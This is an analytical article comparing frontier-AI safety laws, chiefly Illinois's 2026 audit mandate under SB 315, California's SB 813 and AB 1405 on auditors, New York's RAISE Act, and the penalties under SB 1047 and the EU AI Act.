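Illinois was the first state to require independent yearly audits of large frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as 7 July and describes the act as modeled largely on California's and New York's laws.

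LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill received its first floor amendment on 11 May and had passed both houses by 29 May. The Senate approved it by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, and it had sponsors from both parties.

An earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, would also have required developers to hire a "reputable third-party auditor" every calendar year to report on whether they had followed their own safety protocols.

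### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, covers the same large developers as California's law. Each company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents to the state is in section 15, and the whistleblower rules are in section 20, so neither is part of the compulsory audit.

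Illinois did not copy SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the parts of section 22603 that an auditor would have found hardest to judge. An Illinois auditor must report a material failure to run the tests that a developer promised in its framework, but does not have to decide whether those tests would have been enough.

The audit still requires some judgment about danger. If a developer publishes a claim that its model poses no serious biological risk, the auditor has to consider whether the claim is materially false or misleading. The developer has a defense if the claim was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. An auditor could therefore concentrate on what the developer knew when it made the claim, which is usually easier to establish than how dangerous the model is.

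SB 1047 would have left the rules on auditors' independence to a state agency. Illinois put the main ones in the act:

- The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.
- It must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
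- The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the results.

These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the act does not require developers to change auditors after a set number of years. It also does not direct any state body to write detailed audit rules, so auditors in 2028 will rely on general professional standards, as they would have in SB 1047's first year. The lack of detailed rules matters less because the audit is narrower.

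The auditor can see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on company premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make it harder for a spy or a careless auditor to leak details of a model's weaknesses. They also leave the auditor with less evidence if the developer later disputes the findings.

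The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Latham & Watkins notes, so the first auditors can examine a year of compliance with the rules on model reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. But the duty to publish and follow a framework begins on 1 January 2028, the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor hired that day would have no past compliance with that part of section 10 to check. The same companies will by then have published frameworks under California's law for two years, and a sensible auditor would start with those. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

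### Who sees the Illinois report, and for how long

In Illinois, the auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. SB 1047 would have required a list of every violation the auditor identified, however small. The Illinois report must also name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain what information they reviewed and how. Readers could therefore tell whether the auditor tested anything or only read documents, unless the developer redacted that part.

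The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. SB 1047 set no such deadline. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

Illinois officials have a weaker right to the full report than California's Attorney General would have had. On request, the developer must give them access to the report "with redactions", although they should already have the redacted copy. Another section exempts any unredacted audit report in their possession from the state's public records law. The drafters evidently expected officials to obtain full reports sometimes, perhaps during an investigation, but gave them no routine way to do so.

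This makes it harder to catch a developer that hides an embarrassing finding. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, but it could describe a skipped test as "security information". The following year's auditor is probably the best safeguard, as under SB 1047.

A developer must keep the full report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Here "a frontier model" could mean the audited models or any frontier model the company deploys. Suppose a 2028 audit covers two models, the company withdraws both in 2030, and it keeps releasing new frontier models until 2040. The company could discard the report in 2035 under the first reading, but would have to keep it until 2045 under the second. The audit covers the company as a whole, which favors the second reading.

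"Deployed" means available to third parties, so a model the company uses only internally does not extend the period. SB 1047 had much the same gap.

### What a breach costs in Illinois

The act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A violation does not have to cause harm to be penalized, and failing to have an independent audit counts as a violation. This closes the most obvious gap in SB 1047, which set no fixed fine for a developer that refused to hire an auditor.

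The penalty is also large enough to affect whether a developer skips an audit. If an audit costs $500,000, thezvi's upper estimate for SB 1047, a developer that skips it could owe $1 million in the first year and $3 million in the second. A court could impose less, because the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. A very rich company might still prefer to pay, but it would have to defy the law publicly.

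A developer can also owe a penalty for not following its own framework. The Attorney General could base a complaint on an auditor's finding of such a failure. That should make the audit useful to the state, but may also make the developer's staff less frank with the auditor.

Unlike SB 1047, the act does not fine dishonest auditors, so the state would have to use other laws against them.

Illinois also differs from California on incident reports. It defines an incident the same way, but developers have only 72 hours to report one after they learn enough to reasonably believe it has occurred. They must report to the Attorney General as well as the emergency management agency. A company that operates in both states will probably follow the Illinois deadline.

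### California's laws on auditors

Newsom signed two more bills on 9 September 2026, both concerning the people who audit AI systems. CIO Dive described them as a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI models. Neither bill requires any developer to be audited.

The enacted text of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the new chapter does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit. McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary and says it carries out the expert group's recommendation on third-party evaluation.

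The law requires the Government Operations Agency, which would have written SB 1047's audit rules, to decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their expertise in assessing AI risks, their staff, and how they manage conflicts of interest. It must also set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. Companies could use the title as a quality mark when choosing an auditor.

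Earlier drafts offered developers a much stronger reason to volunteer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described a version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body designated by the Attorney General had certified. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official summary of a draft that would have created a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A victim would have needed evidence to overcome that presumption.

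The final law gives audited companies a much smaller benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified by the agency is relevant but not conclusive. SB 1047 used nearly the same words for its four factors on reasonable care. The final law's rule is better because under the immunity draft, a mistaken certificate could have left victims without compensation.

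Legislators also dropped a proposed state commission. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the draft, the commission would have written minimum standards for checking whether an AI system complied with California law, and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond the law's requirements.

AB 1405 sets up the registry of AI auditors that is due by January 2029. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), also settles several questions that SB 1047 left to regulation:

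- Auditors may not evaluate their own work, so a firm that helped write a safety protocol could not audit it.
- They may not have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
- People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the company while the audit continues.
- Someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company must wait 12 months before auditing it.

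The rule on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit became weaker as the bill moved through the Legislature. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. Under the final law, a lead auditor could begin negotiating for a job at a company within days of signing a favorable report on it.

Auditors must keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years, whereas SB 1047 did not require them to keep it. They must also describe anything they could not assess and any material gaps in their access. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional standards instead of the rules on independence and the contents of reports, which should make it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the Attorney General, but AB 1405 sets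 no fines.

The registry could still affect frontier developers that choose to have an audit. AB 1405 covers audits of internal controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law". SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the controls they use to do so probably qualify. If so, from 2029 a developer that voluntarily hired someone to check those controls would have to choose a registered auditor.

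The same reasoning might apply to audits done for Illinois, because a developer is likely to use one framework and one set of controls in both states. If so, the ten-year rule could conflict with the developer's power in Illinois to stop an auditor from keeping materials. The auditor might satisfy both by keeping its own working papers and leaving the developer's documents with the developer, but it would need to settle this before the audit began.

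### Federal law

Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws, as the National Law Review noted. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress or a valid federal regulation can override a state law, and a court can strike it down.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of compliance with its own, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

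Illinois allows a similar substitution for its whole act, but only if the federal rule requires independent third-party audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If a federal standard required companies only to publish safety plans, they would still have to undergo the Illinois audit, unless Congress also preempted the state's law.

### The laws side by side

The table gives the position under each law as enacted, with New York's amendments included.

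| Law | Yearly outside audit | Who sees the audit report | How long records are kept | Maximum penalty for a developer | Does the penalty require harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Yes, from 2026 | Public: redacted copy. Attorney General: full report on request | Full report: while the model is available, plus five years | 10 percent of compute cost, then 30 percent | Yes, or an imminent danger to the public |
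| SB 53 (California, 2025) | No | No audit report | Unredacted originals of published documents: five years | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act (New York, amended 2026) | No | No audit report | No audit report | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Yes, from 2028 | Public and state officials: redacted copy | Full report: while a frontier model is deployed, plus five years | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
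| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, 2026) | No; rules for auditors only | The company that hired the auditor | Auditor's evidence: ten years | None | Not applicable |

### What one developer could owe

The European Union's AI Act uses a different base for its fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The violation must be intentional or negligent, but it need not have harmed anyone. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can fine a provider that refuses access to the model. The act does not require a yearly outside audit of these models.

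Suppose a developer spent $500 million on computing power to train its only frontier model and has a yearly turnover of $20 billion. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty would be 10 percent of $500 million, or $50 million, for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. The European maximum would be 3 percent of $20 billion, or $600 million. The enacted American laws set fixed amounts.

| Law | Maximum if nobody is hurt or in imminent danger | Maximum if the violation injures someone |
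|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No percentage penalty; a court order is possible | $50 million, then $150 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | $600 million | $600 million |

The middle column matters most for audits, since a missing audit rarely injures anyone directly. If this developer hired no auditor, it could owe $1 million in Illinois but would have owed no percentage penalty under SB 1047. Only Illinois attaches a fine to a skipped audit, so comparing just the largest figures would wrongly suggest that SB 1047 punished it 50 times as heavily.

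The order reverses once a violation injures people. The Illinois maximum of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of this company's turnover, SB 1047's $50 million about 22 hours, and the European fine about 11 days. These limits apply to single violations, and a prosecutor could try to prove several. To exceed $50 million in Illinois, the Attorney General would have to prove at least 18 violations, one at $1 million and 17 at $3 million.

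The European Commission would be very unlikely to demand $600 million for a late document, because it has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, and must keep the fine proportionate.

The comparison would change again for a start-up that had raised several billion dollars and spent $500 million on computing power for one model, but had no sales yet. SB 1047's maximum would still be $50 million for a first violation that caused harm, and the European maximum would be €15 million. The start-up would not owe SB 53's $1 million penalty or SB 315's $3 million penalty, because its revenue is below $500 million. It would not need an auditor in Illinois either.

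The revenue test protects small firms from paperwork and is easy to apply. But it can miss a laboratory that builds a very powerful model before selling anything. SB 1047's compute test would have covered that laboratory from its first large training run.
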